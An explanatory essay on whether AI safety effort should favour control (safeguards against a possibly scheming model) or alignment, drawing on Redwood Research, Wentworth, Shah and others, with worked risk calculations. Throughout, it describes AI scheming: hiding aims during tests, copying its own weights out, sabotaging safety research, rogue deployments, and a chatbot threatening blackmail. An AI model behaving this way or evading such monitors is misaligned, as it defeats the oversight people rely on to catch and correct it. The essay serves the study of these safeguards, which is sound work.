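# Control or Alignment: How the Choice of Research Priority Is Argued

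## What is the difference between controlling an AI and aligning it?

AI alignment and AI control are two kinds of technical research that aim to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Alignment means making an AI system that tries to do what its developers or users want. For example, an alignment researcher might look for a training method that leaves a model without harmful aims. Control means setting up safeguards so that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned and tries to. A control researcher might assume that the model has harmful aims and work out how much damage it could do. People in the field disagree over how to divide researchers and money between the two.

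The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. It gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, although nobody had intended it to. That failure was easy to see, but much of the debate over priorities concerns a hidden one that researchers call scheming, in which an AI hides its misaligned aims and works against safeguards to gain power later. (Words such as "aim" and "try" describe what a system's behaviour steers towards, and leave open whether it has any experiences.) A scheming AI would behave well during tests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the organisation behind the current use of the term "AI control", said in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*,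 that however well an AI behaves, its developers have to worry that it is only looking good now so that it can cause problems later.

The debate also depends on how capable the AI is. Early transformatively useful AI means the first AI systems that can substantially reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Redwood Research's case for control covers only early transformatively useful AI. Redwood expects developers to need alignment, or another method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, before they build superintelligence.

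### The compromised employee

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) compares control to corporate security. A company that is serious about security lists the attackers it might plausibly face, including outsiders, customers, contractors and its own employees. It decides what must hold in every case, for example that the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained AI, which a thief would need to run a copy) stay on its servers. Then it argues that even an attacker using the best available strategy would be unlikely to succeed. Making the company robust to a few compromised employees is easier and more reliable than making sure there are never any. Redwood Research wants AI companies to treat a possibly scheming model in the same way.

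In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu illustrates the difference with a hedge fund that wants to stop people stealing its trading strategies. The fund interviews candidates carefully and is a fun place to work, but it lets employees take the strategies home on a USB stick. Other funds would think its managers were idiots. The interviews stand for alignment, and a rule against taking strategies home would stand for control. Xu thinks a fund should obviously have both.

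Shlegeris gave Filan the example of a company that uses AI systems as autonomous researchers with the same permissions as its human staff. A model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer would then probably succeed. The company has control only if such an attempt would very probably fail, even if every model capable of scheming schemed as well as it could. The company tests this with a control evaluation, in which people play the attacker and search for the AI's best strategies for defeating the safeguards. Redwood Research counts it as a success if the developers catch the AI in the act before it does catastrophic harm, since they would then know they had a serious problem and could shut the system down.

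A product of two probabilities shows how the two kinds of work fit together:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the AI schemes) × P(catastrophe, given that it schemes)

Alignment work lowers the chance that an AI schemes, and control work lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. In Redwood Research's illustration, both chances are 10 percent, which makes the overall risk 1 percent. This calculation leaves out everything that can go wrong without scheming, such as honest mistakes by the AI or misuse by people.

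The comparison with employees holds only up to a point, because an AI might be much cleverer than those who check its work, while a disloyal employee usually isn't. Redwood Research accepts that no practical set of safeguards will be enough once the gap in ability between the strongest AIs and their overseers (people and weaker AIs) grows too wide.

### Older and newer versions of the distinction

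In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods for keeping a superintelligent AI safe into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains both plainly. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, capability control includes confining the AI ("boxing"), limiting its abilities, and setting tripwires that trigger a shutdown. Motivation selection includes writing human values into the AI directly or giving it a procedure for working them out. The next guide, *Superintelligence 14*, summarizes the question as which set of methods is best in a given situation, and Bostrom did not ask people to pick one group. The earlier guide adds its own concern that boxing and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence while someone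 less careful builds another.

Redwood Research applied the idea of control to a different kind of AI. In a 2023 paper, its researchers tested safeguards in a simple programming setting and demonstrated a way to evaluate whether a given set of safeguards could control a model. The 2024 post extended the idea to how companies train and use powerful AI. It also complained that technical researchers worried about scheming had mostly either worked on alignment or failed to distinguish it from control.

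Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, told Filan that control could in some sense be renamed "boxing", but that the name would mislead because it suggests only restriction, and much of control is observation. If people regularly review 1 percent of an AI's actions and find nothing wrong, the AI can only rarely be doing anything a reviewer would catch. Control also uses weaker AIs, too limited to be plausible schemers, to monitor stronger ones. People who talk about boxing also tend to imagine an extremely powerful system with almost no freedom to act. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had in mind systems roughly as capable as humans, with fairly broad permissions, because developers want them to do a lot of work.

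Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) uses a newer pair of terms, "motivation control" and "option control", that is closer to Bostrom's. On his account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. Developers can therefore either close off rogue options or make cooperation more attractive to the AI, for instance by credibly offering it payment. Bostrom also put incentives under capability control. Redwood Research's notion of control is narrower, since its safeguards have to hold against an AI that is already trying to defeat them.

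"Control" has another meaning in writing on policy. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. In that sense, perfect alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control. Redwood Research calls an AI "uncontrollable" if it is too capable for safeguards to restrain, though such an AI could still be safe if it is aligned. An aligned superintelligence could therefore be under control in the policy sense but uncontrollable in Redwood's.

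### "It could not" and "it would not"

The meaning of "alignment" also varies. In its post, Redwood Research mostly uses the word to mean that a model is not scheming, and notes that most people require more than that. Xu defines alignment as ensuring that AIs "do what you want them to do", and control as ensuring that if AIs are not aligned, people are still all right and can still get useful work out of them.

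Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that on definitions like Xu's, control looks like a part of alignment. If safeguards leave an AI no way to misbehave, it does what its developers want and so counts as aligned. (Shah allowed one exception, where developers notice scheming and stop using the AI.) He suggested either defining alignment as a model reliably doing what people want regardless of its surroundings, or speaking of a model that is *trying* to do what people want. Both options keep safeguards out of the definition, which is why the word "tries" matters in the definition at the head of this section.

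Shah had a second and larger complaint, that most research topics do not belong to one side. He sorted a number of them:

| Topic | What it involves | Shah's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Debate theory | Theory of training in which AIs argue against each other before a judge | Clearly alignment |
| Some forms of process supervision | Feedback on the steps of an AI's work as well as the result | Clearly alignment |
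| Removing affordances | Taking away means of action, such as an internet connection | Clearly control |
| Interpretability | Study of what happens inside a model | Either |
| Critique models | AIs that look for faults in another AI's output | Either |
| Most versions of eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to report what it knows | Either |
| Generating inputs on which models behave badly | A search for situations that bring out misbehaviour | Either |
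| Anomaly detection | Flagging cases that depart from the normal run | Either |
| Capability evaluations | Measuring what a model is able to do | Either |
| Faithful chain of thought | Making a model's written reasoning match the reasoning behind its answers | Either |

Greenblatt agreed. He did not think it productive to classify research directions at all, and said that "control" and "alignment" are meant to classify reasons for believing that people are safe from an AI. The reason can be that the AI could not do anything terrible without its developers catching it (control), or that it would not do anything terrible (alignment).

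Adversarial training shows why this is the better way to draw the line. Developers put a model in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, and train it further whenever it misbehaves. Greenblatt told Filan that the technique can serve either purpose. The procedure is the same, but developers hope to draw different conclusions from it. A developer who relies on "it would not" hopes that the training removes the bad behaviour, while one who relies on "it could not" treats a serious lapse as a discovery and stops to reconsider. Greenblatt was wary of the first use on its own, because a model that stops misbehaving under such training may have become either aligned or better at hiding.

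Shah did see something distinctive in work that goes by the name of control, which is its style. Such work is unusually concrete about what might go wrong, and it tries to give assurance by assuming the worst case. But an alignment researcher could adopt those habits too, and how far everyone should adopt them is a separate dispute. (Shah himself likes control and thinks it should get more effort, though he found Xu's recommendation too strong.)

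### Three questions about priority

People who argue over whether control or alignment "matters more" are often answering different questions. One is what a company should put in place around the AI it is about to train or use. Here a company has little reason to choose between control and alignment, because each can add to the case that the AI is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence at Google DeepMind. The first is training an aligned model, and the second is safeguards that treat the AI as an untrusted insider in case that training fails. When the company published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring and containing possibly misaligned agents, Shah still described alignment as the first line of defence (Axios, *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, 2026).

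What the field as a whole should fund depends on marginal value, which is how much one more unit of work would reduce risk, given the work already being done. Xu's rule is to move people between control and alignment until one more unit of research in either would reduce the probability of disaster by the same amount. He guessed that for his readers this meant a nearly even split. An approach can be indispensable and still have a low marginal value because many people already work on it. Someone may therefore recommend shifting effort to control while believing that alignment is harder and ultimately more important.

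A thought experiment in Redwood Research's post shows how easily the question of what to research is confused with the question of what to implement. A company has two safety teams, one much more competent than the other, and must assign one to making scheming unlikely and the other to control. Redwood Research would assign the better team to control if the aim is to address the risk from powerful AI over the following eight years. Shah replied that this makes sense as a choice between plans to implement but makes little sense as advice about research, because most research helps with both. Greenblatt answered that the example concerned a company about to train and deploy dangerous AI and was not meant to cover the research done in the years before.

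Xu told readers who work on alignment that there was roughly a 45 percent chance that they would do better, by their own values, to switch to control. That roughly follows from his even split between the two if about nine in ten researchers in the field work on alignment. Among 100 researchers, 40 of the 90 working on alignment would have to move, which is 44 percent. But applying the split for the whole field to an individual treats researchers as interchangeable. Someone with ten years in computer security and someone who proves theorems about debate could agree on the split for the field and on the size of the danger, and still have good reason to choose different work.

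## Why might control protect more than alignment in the near term?

A scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if its developers' alignment work fails to stop it from scheming and their safeguards fail to stop it from doing serious harm. In a 2024 Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris call alignment and control two lines of defence against scheming, and argue that control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment.

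The risk is a product of two probabilities, so halving either one halves the risk, and having two lines of defence is no reason to prefer one of them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris favour control in the near term because they think work on it reduces risk more than the same amount of work on alignment. They give four reasons: nobody knows how to make sure that an AI isn't scheming, developers can test control much more reliably than alignment, control needs no scientific breakthrough, and it only has to work until developers catch an AI misbehaving.

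The post also lists ways to disagree. Some people think AIs are extremely unlikely to scheme even if developers hardly try to prevent it. Others expect developers to try hard to prevent scheming and probably succeed. On either view, control adds little. Even someone who takes scheming seriously might see no point in *researching* control, because they expect human supervision and ordinary computer security to be enough, or because they think nothing a company would realistically do could work. The case for control research therefore holds only if control is feasible but hard enough to need research.

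Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew that people worried about AI takeover had heard similar proposals before and rejected them. When machine-learning researchers first hear that AI might take over, they often answer that people would keep it under control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree with critics that this answer usually ignores how powerful many AIs would be together, and ignores that schemers would collude and try to avoid detection. They claim only that companies could, with a lot of effort, substantially reduce the risk from early transformatively useful AI.

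### Testing what an AI can do

In a control evaluation, a company first decides which of its models might be scheming. Redwood Research knows of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence without a scientific breakthrough, by showing that a model isn't capable enough to scheme. In 2024 it judged that GPT-4 wasn't capable enough. For each model that might be scheming, a red team, which plays the attacker, trains the model to carry out the strategies the team has found, then estimates how likely the model would be to succeed against the company's safeguards.

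Evaluators were already running a simpler version of this test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Redwood Research regards such a test as a control evaluation without safeguards. As long as a model is too weak to do great harm even without safeguards, its developers need nothing more. Once it is strong enough, they also have to find out whether it could get past their safeguards, which is still a question about what the model can do.

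Alignment tests are meant to measure what a model *would* do, but a scheming model can behave however its testers hope it will. Redwood Research gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether training a model to be honest about some subjects also makes it honest about its own misdeeds. The researcher trains the model to misbehave in certain situations, then trains it to be honest about other subjects, and finally asks about the misbehaviour. If the model confesses, the method appears to work. But a model that was already scheming before the experiment might confess so that people would trust a method that fails when it matters.

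This problem is specific to scheming. A model that merely exploits flaws in how its developers score its work has no reason to sabotage a test of its alignment, so that behavior is much easier to measure.

Alignment tests have become more systematic since 2024. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) proposed a way to measure progress in alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Researchers run an automated auditor on a model many times with different sets of tools, then compare its success rates to see which tools help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models for testing such auditors. Each model has a hidden behaviour, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked.

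The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Marks. He argued that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Someone who doesn't go as far as Ngo can still doubt how much a good score on AuditBench reveals about scheming. Researchers put the flaws into AuditBench's models, so they already know what the flaws are. A tool that finds them might miss a flaw that arose unplanned during training, particularly in a more capable model. The scores help people improve their auditing tools, but a company deciding whether to deploy a suspect model needs to know whether that particular model is scheming. Researchers running a control evaluation don't have to settle this, because they assume the model is scheming.

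The two kinds of test can also support each other. Another Redwood Research post, on the quality of alignment assessments, says that developers could in theory measure how well a model can evade detection, for instance by checking whether it can notice that it is being tested or control what its written reasoning reveals. The result would help them decide how far to trust an assessment. If a model couldn't have fooled the assessors, its good behaviour is some evidence of alignment, and that evidence rests partly on a measurement of capability.

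Fabien Roger, an empirical AI safety researcher, also thinks that progress is easier to see in control than in alignment. In his view, the most fruitful interpretability work has borrowed from control by testing its methods on models with deliberately built-in flaws, as AuditBench does. He makes an exception for attempts to raise current models' average scores on alignment tests, where progress is easier to see, but he expects AI companies to do that work anyway.

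### What a red team might miss

A control evaluation is only as good as the red team that carries out the attacks. In *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic asks how anyone could be 99.9 percent sure, rather than 70 percent sure, that a red team has caught everything. The developers fail if an AI can get through by even one route that nobody looked for.

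Redwood Research accepts that a red team must be at least as good as the AI at finding attacks. It thinks this is achievable for early transformatively useful AI because a red team can think for a long time, use AI tools and learn exactly which safeguards are in place. The team can also work out why an attack failed and try again, whereas an AI whose attack fails may have given itself away.

The post compares control with the security of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects huge holdings from many would-be thieves. Thieves can attack Coinbase repeatedly from new internet addresses, while an AI that makes repeated attempts risks discovery. Even so, Greenblatt and Shlegeris think controlling an AI is probably harder than protecting Coinbase.

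Another reply to the sceptic is that developers can evaluate the model they are about to use, with the safeguards they have chosen and on the tasks they have in mind, so they don't have to infer from a study of GPT-4 what a much stronger model could do. They can also repeat the evaluation during training. Much of today's research is then practice for running such evaluations later. This addresses the worry that results from current models won't carry over to future ones, but even then the red team could fail to imagine an attack that the AI would think of.

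Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe given scheming below 1 percent, the actual chance is probably more like 5 to 20 percent, because the evaluation may have gone wrong.

Shlegeris later went further in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, conceding that control evaluations can't completely escape "methodological messiness". One difficulty is deciding which models to trust, and he suspects that the idea of a trusted model won't be solid enough to use by the time control is important. This matters because the 2024 post relied on GPT-4 to help watch stronger models, and was much more pessimistic about the case where models of that kind couldn't be trusted. Control still looks easier to test than alignment, but Shlegeris now thinks control evaluations have less of an advantage in simplicity than he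 used to.

### Control without a breakthrough

Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted a strategy that companies could carry out with existing science. They therefore set aside methods that depend on how a schemer's training generalizes or on what happens inside it, since nobody knew how to check whether those methods would work on a real schemer. They were cautious because companies might need protection from scheming soon, and no line of research that could make control unnecessary seemed overwhelmingly likely to succeed. They thought it plausible that such research would produce nothing usable even after ten years.

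Xu also argues that people can plan how to control an AI without first settling what deception is, how likely it is or when dangerous AI will arrive. They can pick a plausible scenario, assume a level of capability and some success at alignment, and work through what might happen. They can also draw on long experience of keeping national security secrets and stopping employees from stealing data, although Xu thinks AI changes the problem enough that it needs separate work. He adds that control research might be easier for AIs to automate, and easier for people to do when time is short.

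Xu also thinks control is easier to defend to outsiders. A successful control proposal comes with an argument that established security professionals might find convincing if they thought about it. Many alignment proposals depend on doubtful assumptions about how thinking or training works, and Xu sees no comparable profession that could vouch for them. This could matter a great deal to a safety researcher who has to persuade a company's management. But security professionals mostly know about human thieves and spies, so their approval would be weak evidence that a red team had measured an AI's abilities correctly.

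In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped that companies would publicly commit to running control evaluations, perhaps with outside evaluators. They thought standards of evidence would be easier to agree on for control than for other approaches. They also expected control to take a lot of resources, perhaps 10 percent of a company's total once AI had doubled the speed at which the company worked.

Shlegeris has since become less hopeful that companies will meet such standards. In Redwood Research's later post, he wrote that AI companies consider them too costly and that he thinks strong regulation is less likely than he once did. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years of that post, he thinks it more likely than not that no leading company will have a plan that demonstrably keeps the risk of catastrophe below 1 percent a year. Even though control may not need a scientific breakthrough,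 it requires companies to spend money and accept delays.

The remaining reason to favour control is that it doesn't have to work forever. Redwood Research counts catching the AI misbehaving as a success, since the developers could then shut it down. Even a company that felt forced to keep using its AI would have new tests and remedies to try after the discovery.

The value of catching an AI misbehaving depends on how people respond, which a control evaluation can't measure. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest leaving the response out of the evaluation and making an educated guess about it. If a company caught its AI and then carried on much as before, counting the catch as a success would make the safeguards look better than they were.

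### The eight-year claim

From these premises, Greenblatt and Shlegeris concluded that control was much more tractable than alignment for reducing the risk from scheming within the next eight years. They would assign the better of the two safety teams in their thought experiment to control, because they think the quality of the control measures has more influence on the risk in that period.

The claim applies only to scheming, and only until about 2032. It doesn't address whether control or alignment matters more for superintelligence. It also depends on the state of research in 2024. A reliable test for scheming would remove much of control's advantage, because developers could then tell whether their alignment work was succeeding. Someone could agree that control is easier to test and still reject the claim, for example because they expect companies to ignore the test results.

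### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's next model has a 20 percent chance of scheming, and that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe half the time. The risk is then

20% × 50% = 10%.

If alignment work halves the chance of scheming, the risk falls to

10% × 50% = 5%.

Now suppose that the company works on control instead, and that its control evaluation reports a chance of catastrophe given scheming of less than 1 percent. Taken at face value, this would bring the total risk below 0.2 percent. With Greenblatt and Shlegeris's correction, the chance of catastrophe given scheming is between 5 and 20 percent, and the total risk lies between

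20% × 5% = 1% and 20% × 20% = 4%.

Control does better in this example because the example assumes that alignment work halves the chance of scheming, while control work cuts the chance of catastrophe given scheming by a factor of 2.5 to 10. To do equally well, alignment work would have to bring the chance of scheming down to between 2 and 8 percent. That may be possible, but the company would have trouble finding out whether it had happened and might be unable to show it to anyone else.

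If the company does both, the risk falls to between 0.5 and 2 percent. Alignment work removed five percentage points of risk on its own, but it removes only half a point to two points when added to control, because control has already removed much of the risk. Likewise, control reduces risk by less at a company that has already made scheming unlikely.

The example also shows why control alone may not be enough. If the company knew that its model was scheming, the corrected risk would be 5 to 20 percent, which is very high for a catastrophe. To bring the total risk down to 1 percent with the same safeguards, the company would need the chance of scheming to be no higher than 20 percent if the corrected risk is 5 percent, and no higher than 5 percent if it is 20 percent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris strongly prefer that companies have both lines of defence.

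Xu treats alignment as a matter of degree and says that what matters is whether an AI is aligned enough for people to use it safely. Control lowers the level of alignment they need.

### When both lines of defence fail together

In the example so far, the strength of the safeguards doesn't depend on whether the AI schemes. Roger argues that this makes control look better than it is. If a company discovers that its model is scheming, the model is probably more capable and more subtle than the company thought, and so better at sabotage. Alignment is probably also harder than the company thought, so later AIs are more likely to scheme too. That makes it more important to prevent sabotage that would help those later AIs, such as deliberately poor safety research.

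Roger adds that the company may badly misunderstand its own training. For example, it might not be training its model on the data its dashboards show. A company that makes a mistake like that may well have made mistakes in its safeguards too.

People should ask how well the safeguards would hold in the situations where AIs really do turn out to scheme. If they instead imagine swapping a schemer into an otherwise normal situation, they miss what else would be different.

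A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that the company is equally likely to be in an easy world, where its model has a 5 percent chance of scheming, or a hard world, where the chance is 35 percent. The average is 20 percent, as before. Suppose also that the safeguards are nine times as likely to fail against a schemer in the hard world as in the easy one. To keep the same averages as before, the chance of failure is 1 percent in the easy world and 9 percent in the hard one at the optimistic end of the range. At the pessimistic end, it is 4 percent and 36 percent. The total risk then lies between

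½ × 5% × 1% + ½ × 35% × 9% = 1.6%

and

½ × 5% × 4% + ½ × 35% × 36% = 6.4%.

The averages are the same as in the original calculation, but the risk is 60 percent higher. If the model is a schemer, the company has a seven in eight chance of being in the hard world, where its safeguards are weakest.

| What the company does | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if failures go together |
|---|---|---|
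| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Alignment work that halves the chance of scheming | 5% | 5% |
| Control work | 1% to 4% | 1.6% to 6.4% |
| Both | 0.5% to 2% | 0.8% to 3.2% |

The table assumes that without control work a schemer succeeds half the time in either world, and that alignment work halves the chance of scheming in both. On these assumptions, control still does better than alignment over most of its range, but now does worse at the pessimistic end.

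The assumption about alignment work is generous, though. If alignment is harder in the hard world, work on it will probably achieve less there. Suppose it eliminates scheming in the easy world but only reduces the chance of scheming from 35 to 25 percent in the hard one. The remaining risk is then 6.25 percent, almost the same as the worst figure for control. Roger's point is therefore a reason to expect less from both control and alignment, and it doesn't clearly favour alignment.

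The 60 percent increase might also count some of the risk twice. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's risk estimate of 5 to 20 percent already assumes scheming, so it may include part of what Roger describes. But they attribute that risk to possible failures in the evaluation, which is only one of the things that could go wrong in a hard world. A careful evaluation of the actual model would also reduce the chance that its abilities surprise the company. It would help less with mistakes in the company's understanding of its own training, because the evaluators may be relying on the same faulty records.

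## Does most of the danger come from early AI or from superintelligence?

Redwood Research's case for control rests on the view that scheming is the main way the first very useful AI systems could cause a catastrophe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in response that most of the danger comes from later, much stronger AI, and that control research does little to reduce it.

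Wentworth says that practically all control research deals only with scheming and only with early transformatively useful AI. Redwood Research accepts the limit to early AI, so the two sides mostly agree about what control can do. They disagree about how much of the total risk control addresses.

### Two stages of AI

Wentworth starts with a simplified model in which early AI, at roughly human level, comes before superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people solve some technical problems before building it. Those problems look hard, and he thinks nobody knows how to solve them. As he understands it, supporters of control hope early AI will do much of this work. If so, early AI most needs to give right answers. It could also attack people directly or deliberately set them up to fail later, but Wentworth thinks these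 dangers were never most of the risk.

In a footnote, he accepts much of what control researchers believe about scheming. He often hears researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 2 to 20 percent, because they think early AI is about that likely to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for successful early scheming, but he objects that they leave out the larger danger that comes afterwards.

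Whether 2 to 20 percent is a small share of the total depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will almost certainly end in disaster can accept a 10 percent chance of an earlier disaster and still regard it as a minor part of the problem. Preventing the earlier one also achieves little if people then die in the later one. But someone who expects superintelligence to turn out fine could accept the same 10 percent and conclude that early scheming is most of the danger. Two people can therefore agree about early schemers and disagree about control because one of them thinks aligning superintelligence is much harder. (Even pessimism about superintelligence might not settle the matter, since a commenter who put invented numbers into Wentworth's model concluded that both kinds of work deserved billions of dollars.)

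### How a company could fool itself

In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers typical, a company builds early AI and notices that it can greatly speed up research. The company's alignment team asks it how to align superintelligence. Without intending to deceive anyone, the AI produces slop, which is output that looks good to its reviewers but is wrong or useless. The team can't safely test the answer by building a superintelligence, and it has experience only with weaker AI, so it believes it has a solution. The company then builds superintelligence, and if anyone ever discovers the mistake, it is too late to fix it.

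Wentworth illustrates slop with an image search for "baby peacock", which returned AI-made pictures of little birds with fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks don't have those tails, but someone who has never seen a chick can't easily tell which pictures are false. At some point somebody has to look at a real bird, and there will be no real superintelligence to look at before people need to know how to align it.

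Nobody in this story is trying to deceive anyone, so safeguards against scheming would detect nothing. In one of Wentworth's variants, someone uses clever tools to examine the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming. Even if that conclusion is correct, the AI's solution may be wrong.

Several other variants concern the company. It might never ask its alignment team to work on superintelligence, or its leaders might want the team mainly to make the project look safe. Even if the team works in good faith, a large organisation might implement only a simplified version of the team's solution, which then fails.

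In the remaining variants, the researchers misjudge the AI's work. The AI might flatter them with clever arguments for ideas they already like. They might ask it to criticise or prove its own proposal and get arguments with subtle, fatal gaps. This could happen because finding an argument that persuades those particular researchers is much easier than solving the problem. Or they might devise a test for slop that doesn't measure what they think it does. Wentworth adds that stranger failures, each unlikely, together account for a lot of the risk.

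One commenter replied that no technical research could fix bad leadership, and that poor scientific judgement would ruin every kind of safety research, so the list gave no reason to single out control. Wentworth disagreed with the first point. He argued that in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, organisations coordinate much more easily, officials can base rules on sound models, and mediocre researchers are less likely to confuse themselves. The commenter answered that failing to ask for help is a leadership problem whatever the state of the science. On the second point, Wentworth conceded that several other areas of safety research had the same weaknesses to some extent. His essay therefore gives less support than its title suggests for moving people from control to the alignment work most researchers do now. He favours work on slop and on the basic science of aligning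 superintelligence.

### Why a capable AI might still produce slop

Another commenter doubted the story because companies would also test their AIs on problems with checkable answers, and an AI that had solved old puzzles in physics or biology could clearly produce more than slop. Wentworth expects the same AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop about alignment. People make predictable mistakes when they judge answers they can't easily check, and training that rewards the answers they prefer will teach an AI to exploit those mistakes. He thought this pattern was already visible in 2025, when AI did best in mathematics and programming contests and worse as answers became harder to check. His argument is therefore compatible with a success such as Anthropic's in 2026, when AI agents found ways to reduce alignment failures that researchers could measure.

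A third commenter thought that an AI as good at alignment research as he was would at least know when it was writing slop. Wentworth gave the example of a language model that only predicts text. With one prompt it might write as an excellent researcher would, and with another it might imitate one of the many less competent people. In the second case, nothing in particular would make it consider what the excellent researcher would have written. An AI's ability to do better therefore doesn't prevent slop unless something in its training makes it use that ability.

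Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that AI agents who aren't scheming could still produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments. In a post about the paper, they explain that such an assessment is meant to estimate the likelihood that the next generation of AI isn't scheming, so an honest mistake in it could let a schemer through. Abram Demski describes the same sequence in a discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), where an AI persuades people to adopt sloppy safety measures and they keep scaling up until they end up with a scheming superintelligence. Slop can therefore be the main failure of early AI even if people are killed by a superintelligence that schemes.

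### Would the lessons carry over?

Control research could still help with superintelligence if what people learned from early AI also applied to later systems. Wentworth notes that control researchers mostly don't expect their own methods to carry over in this way. He is pessimistic too, because he thinks most methods developed for today's kinds of AI would fail after fairly minor changes in how AI works.

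He imagines that companies reach much more powerful AI by having models write out several orders of magnitude more reasoning before they answer. The result would resemble the written records of a whole society more than one person's thoughts, and people could read only a tiny fraction of it. Spot checks wouldn't help much, because the meaning of each passage would depend on so much of the rest, and producing an accurate summary would be a difficult research problem in itself.

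Some part of this society would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were aligned, so an overseer who found such a passage would learn little from it. Wentworth compares the society to a charity whose staff constantly talk about reducing poverty while the charity does something quite different.

The example is a strong objection to safeguards that depend on people reading an AI's reasoning. It is weaker against a control evaluation, which tests what the AI can do, though a red team would have great trouble imitating a whole society. It also rests on one guess about how AI will develop. Wentworth says it counts against much alignment research too. A researcher who found it convincing would have reason to distrust any method that depends on the details of current models.

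### A chain of stronger AIs

The two-stage model leaves out everything between early AI and superintelligence. Wentworth thinks adding more stages doesn't change his conclusion. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve the problem of aligning it. The generation before that has to be safe and also get its successor to solve the problem, and so on back to the first useful AI and the people who build it. At every step, people need the AI to do more than avoid killing anyone.

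Some commenters thought this set the target too high. One argued that early AI only has to help build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is easier than solving the alignment of superintelligence. Another hoped for AIs that were good and trustworthy enough to replace every human safety researcher without being superintelligent. Jake Mendel, who had argued that control depends on AIs inventing new lines of research, agreed that this goal made things much better. But he thought the methods most likely to justify that much trust also had the most unanswered research questions.

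Building a trustworthy successor is an easier goal, but people would still have to judge whether the next AI deserves their trust, and slop could mislead them there too. The commenter who proposed this goal thought it might still be very hard, perhaps mainly because of scheming. If so, pursuing it makes slop less of a problem and gives control a larger role.

### What Shlegeris replied

Buck Shlegeris replied under the essay that Wentworth had given a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but Shlegeris found the essay very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than about 20 percent of all safety research effort.

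His central reason was that stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems "robustly good", meaning that it helps under many different assumptions about what happens later. He felt that sceptics had some obligation to show why people could ignore the harm schemers would do deliberately. He also corrected parts of the description of his field. He thought that control covers some dangers that don't involve scheming, and that it probably reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" AI, though he admitted that the term is vague.

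Shlegeris hadn't published a detailed estimate of how much early scheming matters. He said producing one would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI would unfold, including whether escaped schemers might force developers to build superintelligences they couldn't control and wouldn't otherwise have built. For example, a company might feel that only a much stronger AI could deal with the one that had escaped. He later added that people would find it easier to be cautious if they weren't constantly negotiating with an escaped AI that was gaining power.

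Tyler Tracy, another commenter, described other ways an early schemer could spoil the second stage. It might sabotage safety research. It might also start a rogue deployment, in which copies of itself run without the developer's oversight, and use them for its own research until it had become far more powerful without the company knowing. In such cases the early AI could cause a later catastrophe without killing anyone itself.

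These examples show that the two stages aren't independent, but they don't refute Wentworth. He already counts deliberate, indirect harm by early AI as part of the risk from early scheming, and thinks the total is still small. Shlegeris also has to argue that such harm is likely enough, or changes the second stage enough, to rival slop as a source of risk.

### Both problems may need solving

In a different reply, a commenter granted most of Wentworth's argument, supposing that scheming might be five to ten times less important than slop. The commenter argued that without solutions to both, people still might not get useful and careful work out of AI slightly more capable than humans. Humanity might then survive only by solving both or by pausing AI development for a long time.

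If people divided their effort in proportion to these two dangers, control would get about 17 percent when scheming was one-fifth as important as slop and 9 percent when it was one-tenth as important. The first figure is close to Shlegeris's 20 percent, so someone could accept much of Wentworth's ranking and still recommend a substantial control programme. But this split doesn't account for how much risk additional work would remove, and neither Wentworth nor Shlegeris estimated that for another year of work on slop. If nobody knows how to make progress on slop, the next researcher could reduce more risk by working on control, even though slop is the larger danger.

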